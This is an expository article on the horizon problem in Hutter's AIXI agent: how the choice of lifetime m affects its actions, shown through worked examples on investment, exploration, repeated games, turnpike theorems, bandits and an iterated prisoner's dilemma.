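# The horizon problem in AIXI: choosing how far ahead a universal agent plans

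## How AIXI chooses an action, and where the lifetime enters

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of how an ideal learning agent would behave if it started with no knowledge of its surroundings and had unlimited computing power. The definition combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory prescribes the best action for an agent that knows the probability of every outcome. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, supplies probabilities to an agent that does not know them, provided that some computer program could generate the data. The definition fits on one line, but no computer can evaluate it exactly, and researchers use it mainly as a theoretical upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places AIXI at the top of the scale of machine intelligence.

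The horizon problem is how to choose $m$ in that line. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards up to time step $m$. The theory doesn't determine $m$, so someone has to choose it before the agent takes its first action.

### The interaction cycle and the agent that knows its environment

The agent and its environment take turns in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$. The environment responds with an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, here a number between 0 and 1. Rewards can be rare. In chess, an example from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), the reward is 0 in every cycle until a game ends. The history $z_{<k}$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before cycle $k$, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The environment's response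 may also depend on the whole history, so the theory does not assume, as much of reinforcement learning does, that the agent will meet the same situation twice.

Suppose first that the agent knows its environment: for every history and action it knows the probability $\mu(o_k r_k \mid z_{<k}a_k)$ of each response. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, allows two readings of $\mu$. The environment may really be random, or it may be deterministic while $\mu$ records incomplete information about which deterministic environment it is. The value of a policy $\pi$ in cycle $k$ is the expected sum of the rewards still to come, up to cycle $m$:

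$$V^{\pi}_{k,m}(z_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\,r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m \mid z_{<k}\right]$$

Hutter calls the agent with the highest-value policy AIμ. Its value, marked with a star, obeys a recursion:

$$V^{*}_{k,m}(z_{<k}) = \max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\mu(o_k r_k \mid z_{<k}a_k)\left[\,r_k + V^{*}_{k+1,m}(z_{<k}a_k o_k r_k)\right], \qquad V^{*}_{m+1,m} = 0$$

To score an action, one goes through the possible responses, adds to each reward the best value obtainable afterwards, and averages the results by probability. The highest score among the actions is the value of the history. But the "best value obtainable afterwards" is itself a quantity of the same kind, one cycle later, so the calculation has to descend to cycle $m$ before it has any numbers to work with. There the continuation value is zero by definition, and the results pass back from the last cycle to the present one.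 Computer scientists call this alternation of maximising and averaging expectimax. Written out without the recursion, the action of AIμ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1}r_{k+1}}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\dots+r_m\right]\,\mu(o_k r_k \dots o_m r_m \mid z_{<k},\, a_k\dots a_m)$$

### A calculation over two cycles

For example, an agent might have lifetime $m = 2$ and two actions, left and right. In cycle 1, left gives a reward of 0.5 and a blank screen. Right gives either a red light and a reward of 0.2 or a green light and a reward of 0.8, each with probability one half. In cycle 2, the reward is either 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 depends on what happened in cycle 1 and on the second action.

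| Cycle 1 | Reward in cycle 1 | Chance of a 1 after left | Chance of a 1 after right | Best value in cycle 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, blank screen | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| right, red light | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| right, green light | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The calculation starts in cycle 2. After a red light, left is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0) + 0.1 × (0 + 0) = 0.9. The second number in each bracket is the continuation value, which is 0 after the last cycle. Right is worth 0.1, so the agent would go left, and the red branch totals 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The same steps give 1.5 for the green branch. Going right in cycle 1 is therefore worth ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.3, and going left is worth 1.1, so the agent goes right.

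Both first actions bring 0.5 on average in cycle 1, so the whole difference between them comes from the agent's freedom to react to the light in cycle 2. An agent that had to commit to both actions in advance would do better to start with left, because the plan "left, then right" is worth 1.1 and "right, then left" is worth 0.5 + ½ × (0.9 + 0.2) = 1.05. The maximum over $a_2$ stands inside the sum over $o_1 r_1$ because the agent sees the first response before it picks its second action.

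Comparing whole policies gives the same answer. Four policies begin with right, one for each way of assigning a second action to the two lights, and the best of them (left after red, right after green) is again worth 1.3. Hutter works through the equivalence of the two methods for two cycles in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (April 2000), the first statement of the theory. The general proof is the same except that it has more indices.

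### From AIμ to AIXI

An agent in an unfamiliar world does not have $\mu$. AIXI is the same agent with a universal mixture, $\xi$, in the place of $\mu$. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1}r_{k+1}}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left[r_k+\dots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

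The formula is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with the sum over programs $q$. Each program represents a possible environment. A universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, runs $q$ on the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$, and the program prints observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs whose output matches $o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m$ exactly. The cycles before $k$ have already happened, so this condition excludes every program that would have printed something other than what the agent saw, and this is the only way AIXI learns.

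Each surviving program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Suppose only two programs were left, with lengths of 10 and 12 bits, and they predicted different futures. The shorter one would have four times the weight, so AIXI would in effect give its prediction a probability of 0.8. The sum of these weights is $\xi$. The formula omits the division that would turn the weights into proper conditional probabilities, because dividing every score by the same number does not change which action is best. Random environments need no separate treatment, since a random environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

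The bracket $[r_k+\dots+r_m]$ is the total reward from the present cycle to the last. It omits past rewards because no action can change them, and it weights every future reward up to $r_m$ equally. Maxima and sums alternate around the bracket as in AIμ, and the $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action with the highest score. If two actions tie, a fixed ordering of the actions determines which one is chosen.

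Hutter justifies replacing $\mu$ with $\xi$ by a convergence result carried over from Solomonoff's theory. If the true environment is computable, the predictions of $\xi$ for the agent's actual course of action approach those of $\mu$ as the history grows. The mixture thus solves the problem of the unknown environment by a general rule, without anyone having to guess what the environment is like. There is no comparable rule for choosing $m$, although $m$ appears in every layer of the formula. It determines how far a program's output has to run, which reward is the last to count, and where the chain of maxima and sums ends.

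### Why the sum has to stop somewhere

Without a final cycle, the backward calculation cannot start, because the value in each cycle $k$ depends on the value in cycle $k+1$.

Comparing the total rewards of whole policies avoids the recursion, but it fails over an endless future because the totals can be infinite. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 in every cycle, a second earns 1 in every tenth cycle and 0 in the others, and a third earns 0 for the first million cycles and 1 in every cycle after that. All three totals are infinite, so the sum ranks the policies equal, though any sensible criterion should put the first ahead of the other two. If the sum stops at cycle $m = 1000$, the totals are 1000, 100 and 0. Since each reward lies between 0 and 1, the sum from cycle $k$ to a finite cycle $m$ always lies between 0 and $m-k+1$, so any two policies can be compared.

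Hutter says the main reason for assuming a finite lifetime $m$ is that the limit $m \to \infty$ "might not exist". A finite lifetime also makes the best policy computable when the environment is known and computable. The 2003 text makes it one of four finiteness assumptions. A finite set of observations and bounded rewards ensure that expected values exist, and a finite set of actions ensures that some action attains the maximum. Hutter justifies the fourth assumption, the finite horizon, more loosely, saying that it "avoids various technical and philosophical problems". Giving later rewards ever smaller weights (discounting) can also keep the total reward finite, but then somebody has to choose the weights.

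### Lifetime and horizon

The endpoint need not be the same in every cycle. In the general form of the theory the agent in cycle $k$ counts rewards up to an endpoint $m_k$, and its horizon is the number of cycles that it counts:

$$h_k = m_k - k + 1$$

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) gives AIXI two parameters, the set of actions and a horizon function $m(k)$ whose only constraint is $m(k) \geq k$.

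The simplest choice is a fixed lifetime, $m_k = m$ for every $k$. The horizon then shrinks by one in each cycle. An agent with $m = 100$ counts rewards from 100 cycles when it starts, from 41 in cycle 60, and only the immediate reward in cycle 100. Alternatively, the endpoint can move forward so that the agent always looks the same number of cycles ahead. Repeating the calculation in every cycle yields the policy that was already best in cycle 1 if the lifetime is fixed, but later calculations can favor a different policy if the endpoint moves.

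The designer supplies the endpoint, whichever form it takes, and the agent does not learn it. Experience changes AIXI's behaviour by eliminating programs, and $m$ is not a property of any program. For example, AIXI could learn that its environment gives no rewards after cycle 500, because some programs behave that way and others do not. If $m$ is 1000, the agent will still add up the 500 zeros that follow. If $m$ is 300, it will ignore 200 cycles of rewards, and no observation can correct this.

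Hutter has in mind an agent that exchanges words of about $2^{16}$ bits with its environment and lives for about $2^{32}$ cycles, or about 136 years at one cycle a second. That is far too few cycles to encounter every possible input. These figures are illustrative, and Hutter does not derive the lifetime from anything else in the theory.

### The claim that the theory has no parameters

Hutter presented AIXI as "parameterless" from the start, in the abstract of his April 2000 text. In the body, he notes that AIμ depends on both $\mu$ and the endpoint $m_k$, then states in the next sentence that the model "no longer depends on any parameters" once $\xi$ replaces $\mu$. The second sentence omits $m_k$. Hutter returns to the endpoint some pages later, where he calls the horizon function the only non-trivial dependence that remains.

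In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, from December 2000, Hutter (2000) writes under the heading "(Non)parameters" that one would ideally set $m = \infty$, but that several subtleties rule out at least a naive limit. He calls the choice of lifespan or horizon the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model. In his 2003 text, which appeared in print in 2007, Hutter still announces a "parameter-free" theory in the abstract and still opens the section on the horizon by admitting this arbitrariness.

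The two statements are compatible if AIXI behaves in much the same way for every sufficiently large $m$. Hutter wrote in 2009 that AIXI is essentially unique only if it is essentially independent of its parameters, which he expected to be true but had not proved. He was more confident in the 2012 overview, where he writes that one can fix "any large finite lifetime", that this completes the definition, and that AIXI differs in this respect from Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. This contrast is too generous to AIXI, because picking a number for $m$ completes the definition just as picking a prior completes a Bayesian model, and neither theory determines which choice is right.

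The definition also leaves open the reference machine $U$ and the sets of possible actions and observations. Hutter's early texts treat these choices as minor, but a later result shows that the choice of machine, like the horizon, can matter. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any finite lifetime $m$ there is a universal machine on which every policy is optimal. With two possible actions, the construction puts a string of $m$ bits at the front of each program, and each bit determines whether the environment receives the agent's action in that cycle unchanged or reversed. All such strings have the same length and hence the same weight, so neither action has an advantage in any of the first $m$ cycles. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than $m$. The result also depends on the lifetime, since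 the proof no longer applies if one raises $m$ and keeps the same machine.

The need to choose a horizon remains. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, count a time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions. They state that for tasks of unlimited length, the trade-off between near and distant rewards has no unique optimal solution.

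## When the choice of lifetime changes the action

The missing rule for $m$ would do no harm if AIXI took the same action for every lifetime that a designer might reasonably choose. In some environments the best action is indeed the same for all of them. In others a lifetime that is two cycles longer reverses it. To see where the difference comes from, it helps to write the action of AIμ, the agent that knows its environment, as a function of $m$ while holding the history fixed:

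$$a_k^{(m)} = \arg\max_{a}\left\{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[r_k \mid z_{<k}a\right] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[V^{*}_{k+1,m} \mid z_{<k}a\right]\right\}$$

Only the second term, the expected value of the best continuation, contains the lifetime $m$, so the lifetime doesn't affect the agent's choice if this term is the same for every action. If the term differs between two actions, changing $m$ can reverse their order if it shifts the difference between their continuation values by more than the original gap between their scores.

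### Prediction

The simplest case in which the second term drops out is sequence prediction. In each cycle the agent guesses the next symbol of a binary sequence $s_1s_2s_3\dots$ and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. It needs no other observation, because the guess and the reward together reveal the symbol. For example, the symbol was 0 if the agent guessed 0 and received a reward of 1, or guessed 1 and received a reward of 0.

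Hutter showed in 2000 that AIμ makes the same guess here for every $m$. The proof runs backwards from the last cycle. After cycle $m$ the continuation value is zero, so it certainly does not depend on the agent's past guesses. Now suppose that the continuation value after cycle $k$ depends only on the symbols $s_1\dots s_k$. The second term for a guess $a$ is then

$$\sum_{s}\mu(s \mid s_1\dots s_{k-1})\,V^{*}_{k+1,m}(s_1\dots s_{k-1}s)$$

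and $a$ does not occur in it. Both guesses leave the agent with the same knowledge and the same prospects, so the term cancels in the comparison, and the value in cycle $k$ again depends only on the symbols. Repeating the step leads back to the first cycle. What remains is the instruction to guess the more probable symbol. If the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.7, the agent guesses 1 whether it has one cycle left or a billion. Its total value does grow with the lifetime (it equals $m$ minus the expected number of errors), but the growth is the same for both guesses.

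The proof does not carry over to AIXI, because the universal mixture $\xi$ lacks the symmetry between the two guesses. The mixture also contains programs in which a guess affects later cycles, such as one that gives a reward in every later cycle if the third guess was 0. Until the history rules out such programs, AIXI's continuation term can differ between the guesses, so $m$ can influence the choice. Hutter expects the difference to fade as $\xi$ approaches $\mu$. He proves an error bound for AIXI only with the shortest horizon, $m_k = k$, and only for sequences that a program can print. In that case, every wrong guess removes a weight of at least about $2^{-K}$ from the surviving programs, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. Since the total weight is at most 1, the number of errors is at most about $2^{K}$, which is about a million when $K = 20$. Hutter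 suspects that the true number is closer to $K$. He leaves the analysis of longer horizons in prediction as "a challenge for the future".

### Independent episodes

In most tasks actions do have consequences, but these may last only a limited time. Hutter calls an environment factorizable if its cycles can be divided into episodes and the responses in each episode depend only on the actions and responses in that episode. The probability of a whole history is then the product of the probabilities of its episodes.

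Suppose the present episode ends with cycle $e$, and the lifetime extends beyond it. Whatever the agent does now, the best expected total from cycle $e+1$ to cycle $m$ is the same number $C$. In the last cycle of the episode, every possible response therefore has the same continuation value $C$. The probabilities of the responses add up to 1, so each action's score rises by exactly $C$, and the ranking stays as it was. The same constant then passes back through the earlier cycles of the episode:

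$$V^{*}_{k,m}(z_{<k}) = V^{*}_{k,e}(z_{<k}) + C$$

The agent therefore takes the same action for every $m \geq e$. If no episode is longer than $l$ cycles, a horizon of $l$ is always long enough, and Hutter concludes that $m$ can safely go to infinity in such environments. A shorter horizon can be useless. If an episode lasts 40 cycles and the only reward comes in the fortieth, an agent that looks 10 cycles ahead has no basis for choosing any of its first 30 actions.

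### Repeated games

Hutter's main example of an episodic task is a game such as chess, played repeatedly against an opponent who makes no mistakes. If every game takes $n$ cycles and the agent learns the result only in the last one, AIμ plays the minimax strategy, which means it picks the move whose worst consequence is least bad. It does so for any endpoint if the horizon is at least $n$. A single game of varying length fits the same scheme, because dummy moves can pad a short game to the maximum length.

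This device fails if the next game starts as soon as the last one ends. The old game does not affect the rules of the new one, but it does affect when the new one starts and how many games fit into the agent's lifetime, so the environment no longer factorizes. According to Hutter, the better player will try to keep games short to win more of them, and may even take a quick draw over a long win, while the weaker player will prolong games to lose fewer. The best move then depends on $m$ even if the horizon is longer than the longest possible game.

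A small example, not Hutter's, shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in each game the agent can play boldly or carefully. Bold play ends the game in 10 cycles and wins with probability 0.8, while careful play takes 15 cycles and always wins. A win gives a reward of 1, and any other outcome gives 0. With 15 to 19 cycles left, there is time for only one game, so the agent should play carefully for a reward of 1 rather than an expected 0.8. With 20 cycles left, it can play two bold games for an expected total of 1.6. From there on, starting boldly is always among the best choices, since bold play earns an average of 0.08 per cycle and careful play 0.067. The best first move therefore differs between 19 and 20 cycles, even though both are longer than the longest game.

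In this example the opening choice settles at 20 cycles, which agrees with Hutter's judgement that a horizon much longer than the average game should be enough in practice. He argues that the details of games in the distant future do not affect the present one, but he gives no quantitative analysis. In the 2003 version of the theory, he omits this discussion except for the remark that for games of variable length "the entanglement is also low". He does describe there how AIXI might learn a game from its results alone. At first it loses every time, and it responds by postponing each defeat as long as it can, before it has ever won. This behaviour also requires a long enough horizon, because an agent whose horizon ended before the checkmate would gain nothing by delaying it.

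### An investment that pays off later

The influence of $m$ is much stronger if an action cannot be undone. Suppose the agent has to choose once, in the present cycle, between two courses. The safe course pays 1/2 in every cycle from now on. The investment pays 0 for the first $d$ cycles and 1 in every cycle after that. The agent can never switch. If it counts $n$ cycles, including the present one, the safe course is worth $n/2$. The investment is worth $n-d$ if $n$ is greater than $d$, and nothing otherwise. It is the better choice exactly when

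$$n - d > \frac{n}{2}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad n > 2d$$

For a delay of $d = 10$ the totals are as follows.

| Cycles counted | Safe course | Investment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | safe course |
| 19 | 9.5 | 9 | safe course |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | tie |
| 21 | 10.5 | 11 | investment |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | investment |

The agent knows the environment perfectly in every row, so ignorance does not cause the reversal between horizons 19 and 21. The two extra cycles add little reward, but they change the agent's choice of action, which affects all later rewards. If the environment continues for 1000 cycles, the safe course brings 500 in total and the investment 990, so a designer who sets the horizon at 19 instead of 21 gives up almost half of the attainable reward.

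For any given delay $d$, every horizon above $2d$ leads to the same choice, but no finite horizon is long enough for all delays. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles chooses wrongly when the delay is also $m$. In cycle 1 it compares $m/2$ for the safe course with 0 for investing, so it chooses the safe course, whereas with any lifetime longer than $2m$ it would invest.

### How the mixture weights different delays

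AIXI does not know the delay $d$ when it chooses. Its mixture contains a program for every possible delay, and because the choice comes before the first reward, experience cannot narrow them down unless earlier observations happened to carry information about the delay. The length of each program therefore determines how much weight its delay gets.

All these programs can share the instructions that describe the two courses, and they differ only in the number $d$. The weight of a delay is therefore $2^{-K(d)}$ up to a constant factor, where $K(d)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $d$. Writing out a typical number near one million takes about 20 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. Hutter notes that $2^{-K(d)}$ is at most $1/d$ for most numbers and never falls below a constant times $1/(d\log^2 d)$. Weight therefore tends to fall slowly as delays get longer,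 and some very long delays lose hardly any because they are easy to describe. For example, $2^{2^{16}}$ has almost 20,000 decimal digits but can be specified in a few symbols.

If $w_d$ is the share of the weight that belongs to delay $d$, AIXI values the investment at

$$\sum_{d<n} w_d\,(n-d)$$

and compares this sum with $n/2$. Suppose only the delays 10 and 1000 were possible. If their programs are equally long, each has a share of 0.5, and the investment wins only from $n = 1011$ onwards. If the program for the shorter delay is two bits shorter, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the investment already wins from $n = 27$. The lifetime at which AIXI changes its mind therefore depends on small differences in program length, which in turn depend on the reference machine.

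The mixture also contains a program in which the investment never yields a reward. This program doesn't need to encode a number, so it may well be shorter than the others. If its share of the mixture exceeds one half, AIXI takes the safe course for every lifetime $m$, for a reason unrelated to planning.

For any tolerance, some lifetime is adequate for all but that share of the weight, because the weights have a finite sum and the share of the weight on delays above a limit $D$ goes to zero as $D$ grows. But no algorithm can calculate such a lifetime from the tolerance. Short programs can specify enormous numbers, so the remaining share shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

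### Planning-horizon theorems

Operations researchers face the same question in scheduling when they decide how far ahead a plan must reach for its first steps to be right. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on energy storage, distinguishes the decision horizon, which covers the decisions the operator commits to now (the first 24 in its example), from the planning horizon, over which the operator optimises. A planning horizon is a forecast horizon if its optimal committed decisions are also optimal in the infinite-horizon problem, whatever prices follow after the plan stops. Any longer planning horizon is then a forecast horizon too, so the useful one to find is the shortest, called the minimum forecast horizon.

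A battery is a favourable case for this definition because today's decisions affect later profits through the energy left in store, which the battery's capacity limits. The investment environment has no forecast horizon if the rewards after the endpoint may take any values between 0 and 1. Its two courses never lead back to a common situation, so however far one is ahead after $n$ cycles, a long enough run of later rewards can put the other ahead.

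*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) takes an empirical approach. It solves the same scheduling problem with longer and longer windows, using the true future data, and records the profit for each. The effective planning horizon is the window length at which profit levels off. This is a sensible way to save computing time in battery scheduling, but it can mislead as a general test for the right horizon, because profit may level off and then rise again. In the investment environment with a delay of 10 and 1000 cycles in total, every window from 1 to 19 cycles earns 500 and a window of 21 earns 990, so anyone who stopped testing at 19 would wrongly conclude that looking further ahead doesn't help.

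### Turnpike theorems

Economists and control theorists have proved related results, called turnpike theorems after the American toll road. A driver on a long journey goes out of the way to reach the turnpike, stays on it for most of the distance and leaves it near the destination. *The turnpike theorems for Markov games* (2012), a survey, describes the classical theorem for problems with a finite horizon and no discounting, where the turnpike is a stationary optimal path. The longer the horizon, the larger the share of it that the best plan spends near this path, so the middle of the plan hardly depends on where it ends. Such theorems often assume that the stationary optimal path is unique.

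They also need conditions on how the economy develops. In the growth model of *Treating the Future Equally*, which gives all periods the same weight, a longer planning horizon means more capital and less consumption at each time, so the early decisions keep depending on the endpoint.

For an agent that acts in cycles, the relevant theorems concern Markov decision processes, environments in which the present state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) starts with the classical case of finitely many states and actions, in which a reward's weight is multiplied by a fixed factor $\beta$ below 1 for each step of delay. Let $W^{j}(s)$ be the best value in state $s$ with $j$ steps left, and $W^{\infty}(s)$ the best value with an infinite horizon. As $j$ grows, $W^{j}$ approaches $W^{\infty}$. Let $\Delta$ be the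 smallest amount by which any suboptimal action falls short of the best one in the infinite-horizon problem. Once $W^{j}$ differs from $W^{\infty}$ by less than $\Delta/2$ in every state, the error is too small to make a suboptimal action appear best. For that many remaining steps or more, the finite-horizon agent uses only actions that are optimal for the infinite horizon. The number of remaining steps from which this always holds is called the turnpike integer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is 0.9 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most $10 \times 0.9^{j}$, and 51 steps are enough.

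AIXI in its original form weights all rewards up to $m$ equally, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$. The argument then fails because $W^{j}$ can grow without limit. Piunovskiy proves a replacement under the extra condition that, as the horizon grows, one additional step adds nearly the same amount to the best total in every state. Then, for a long enough horizon, the early decisions are among those that maximise the average reward per step. The condition holds, for example, if the best policies do not cycle through the states with a fixed period and the best attainable average is the same from every starting state. But the theorem determines the action only if a single decision rule maximises the average. If several do, the endpoint may still determine which one the agent follows.

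Piunovskiy also shows what can happen without the condition. In his example the agent uses up a stock, which one can think of as time. Action A takes 2 units and pays 2. Action B pays slightly more, but sometimes takes 3 units. The agent may start an action as long as the stock is not negative. With a payment of 2.2 for B and a probability of one half that it takes 3 units, A earns 1 per unit and B only 0.88, so one would expect A to be the right choice whenever plenty of time is left. The best totals are:

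| Units left | A first | B first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.3 | A |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | B |
| 4 | 6.2 | 5.4 | A |
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.5 | B |
| 6 | 8.2 | 7.5 | A |
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.55 | B |

Piunovskiy proves that the alternation never stops. From an even number, repeated use of A leads to 0, where the agent can still collect one last reward. From an odd number, it leads to 1 and wastes a unit, whereas B may return the agent to an even number. Adding one unit to the agent's time therefore reverses the first action, no matter how long the time already is. However, the advantage of B halves from each odd row to the next, and an agent that ignored the pattern until the end would lose less than 0.4 in total. In the investment environment, by contrast, the loss from a wrong first action grows with every further cycle.

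Computable environments in general satisfy none of these conditions. The theorems rely on a finite set of states to which the agent can return, but AIXI may never meet the same situation twice. Irrevocable actions are a second obstacle. In the investment environment, the best average is 1/2 after one choice and 1 after the other, which violates Piunovskiy's requirement, yet the best first action still stops changing once $n$ exceeds $2d$. His conditions are sufficient for a turnpike but not necessary.

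In other environments, the best first action never settles as $m$ increases, even with simple rules and high stakes. Suppose the agent must choose permanently between two courses whose rewards alternate in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 cycles and so on. The first course gives a reward of 1 per cycle in odd-numbered blocks and 0 in even-numbered ones, and the second does the reverse. At cycle 7 the first course leads by 5 to 2, at cycle 15 the second leads by 10 to 5, and at cycle 31 the first leads by 21 to 10. The lead changes in every block and keeps growing, so the best first action keeps switching as $m$ increases. A few lines of code describe this environment, so it has considerable weight in $\xi$. Hutter supposes that AIXI nevertheless behaves well for large $m$ in a broad class of environments, but the turnpike theorems do not prove this.

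## Behaviour near the end of a known lifetime

An agent with a fixed lifetime has $n = m-k+1$ cycles left in cycle $k$, including the present one, and its choices can change as $n$ shrinks. For example, the investment with a delay of 10 cycles is worth making only if more than 20 cycles remain. If $m = 100$, the agent accepts the offer in cycle 80, when it has 21 cycles left, but rejects it in cycle 82, when it has 19.

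In the last cycle the continuation value is zero for every action, and the formula reduces to

$$a_m = \arg\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_m \mid z_{<m}a\right]$$

In the last cycle of its lifetime, the agent maximises only the next reward. This is the right policy at that point because the agent has no later move to prepare for, but it would be a poor policy in general. Hutter remarks that an agent with a horizon of one cycle would play very bad chess, even if its reward took account of the pieces on the board.

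Hutter also notes that setting the endpoint to $m$ correctly maximises expected reward if the agent is known to live for $m$ cycles, as in an experiment that stops after 100 cycles when $m = 100$. But a designer may choose $m = 100 $ only because the formula needs a number, or because a longer calculation would take too much time. The agent then behaves in the same way, and by refusing the investment in cycle 82 it gives up rewards it would have received.

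### The last cycle in which exploring pays

Exploration stops for a similar reason. Suppose the agent knows an option that pays 0.6 in every cycle. A second option, which it has never tried, pays 1 in every cycle with probability $p$ and otherwise always pays 0. A single trial settles which it is, and after a failure the agent goes back to the known option. With $n$ cycles left, the expected totals are

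$$\text{one trial: } \; pn + (1-p)\cdot 0.6\,(n-1) \qquad\qquad \text{no trial: } \; 0.6\,n$$

The difference between them is $0.4\,pn - 0.6\,(1-p)$, so the trial is worthwhile exactly when

$$n > \frac{1.5\,(1-p)}{p}$$

For $p = 0.1$ the threshold is 13.5 cycles. With 14 cycles left, trying the option is worth 8.42 and ignoring it is worth 8.40. With 13 left, trying it is worth 7.78 and ignoring it 7.80. The agent therefore tries the option with 14 cycles left but not with 13, although its beliefs about the option are the same.

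Since the advantage of a trial grows with $n$, an agent that intends to try the option should do so immediately. The threshold matters mainly for options that appear late. With $m = 100$, the agent tries an option that appears in cycle 87 but ignores one that appears in cycle 88. If the system were actually going to run for 1000 cycles, a trial in cycle 88 would raise the expected total by about 36. Less promising options are worth trying only when more cycles remain. For $p = 0.01$, the agent must have at least 149 cycles left, so with a lifetime of 100 it would not try such an option even in its first cycle.

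Hutter derived a more general condition in 2000, for an agent that searches for the minimum of an unknown function and pays the function's value at whichever point it picks in each cycle. Let $G$ be the expected improvement of a new point over the best one so far, counting a worse point as zero improvement, and let $L$ be the expected loss, counting a better point as zero loss. Then one more trial beats giving up the search if

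$$n > \frac{L}{G}$$

In the example above, $L = 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ and $G = 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$, so $L/G$ is again 13.5. Once the condition fails, it fails in all later cycles too, because an agent that only repeats old points learns nothing that could change $L$ or $G$.

This decline in exploration depends on every cycle's reward counting equally. Hutter also considers a version of the task in which only the last value counts. Failed trials then do not reduce the agent's reward, so it tests a new point in every cycle but the last, when it returns to the best point it has found. AIXI could not learn that task from a single run, because it would receive no informative reward until the run ended.

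Statisticians know the same trade-off as the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown average payoffs. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes a result from 1956 for one known and one unknown machine. The best strategy assigns the unknown machine an index, which depends only on the gambler's present beliefs about it and the number of rounds left. The gambler plays this machine as long as the index exceeds the known payoff, then switches and never comes back. One can read the index as the highest price per round that the gambler should pay to play the machine, given the right to stop early. In the example, a price $g$ per cycle is break-even if $pn(1-g) = (1-p)g$, so the index is

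$$g = \frac{pn}{pn+1-p}$$

| Cycles left | Index of the untried option for $p = 0.1$ | Choice against a known 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | try it |
| 14 | 0.61 | try it |
| 13 | 0.59 | known option |
| 5 | 0.36 | known option |
| 1 | 0.10 | known option |

In the last cycle the index equals the expected payoff, with no added value for information. Lattimore contrasts this with the upper confidence bound, a popular index that does not depend on the time left and is still growing as the end approaches.

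### Defecting against tit-for-tat

The end of the lifetime also affects how the agent treats others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Suppose AIμ plays this game in every cycle against a program called tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first cycle and afterwards copies the agent's previous move. (Dividing the payoffs by 5 would bring them into the range from 0 to 1 without changing any decision.)

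The agent's prospects depend only on the number of cycles left and on what tit-for-tat is about to do. The backward calculation gives these totals:

| Cycles left | Program about to cooperate: agent cooperates | Program about to cooperate: agent defects | Program about to defect: agent cooperates | Program about to defect: agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | **5** | 0 | **1** |
| 2 | 3 + 5 = **8** | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0 + 5 = **5** | 1 + 1 = 2 |
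| 3 | 3 + 8 = **11** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 0 + 8 = **8** | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 4 | 3 + 11 = **14** | 5 + 8 = 13 | 0 + 11 = **11** | 1 + 8 = 9 |

With two or more cycles left, defecting gains 2 points at once but loses at least 3 later. The agent therefore cooperates until the last cycle, then defects. Over ten cycles it earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout.

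*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives the same best response to tit-for-tat, but points out that a player has to remember the round number to carry it out. If using memory reduces a player's payoff and later payoffs count for less, the 2 points gained at the end of a long game may not make up for the loss. AIXI's definition includes no penalty for computation, so AIXI always takes the 2 points.

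Between two players who reason about each other, cooperation would collapse much earlier. Both will defect in the last round, whatever happened before. Cooperating in the second-last round cannot earn goodwill, so both defect there too, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. As *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) notes, defection in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither player could improve on from any point in the game.

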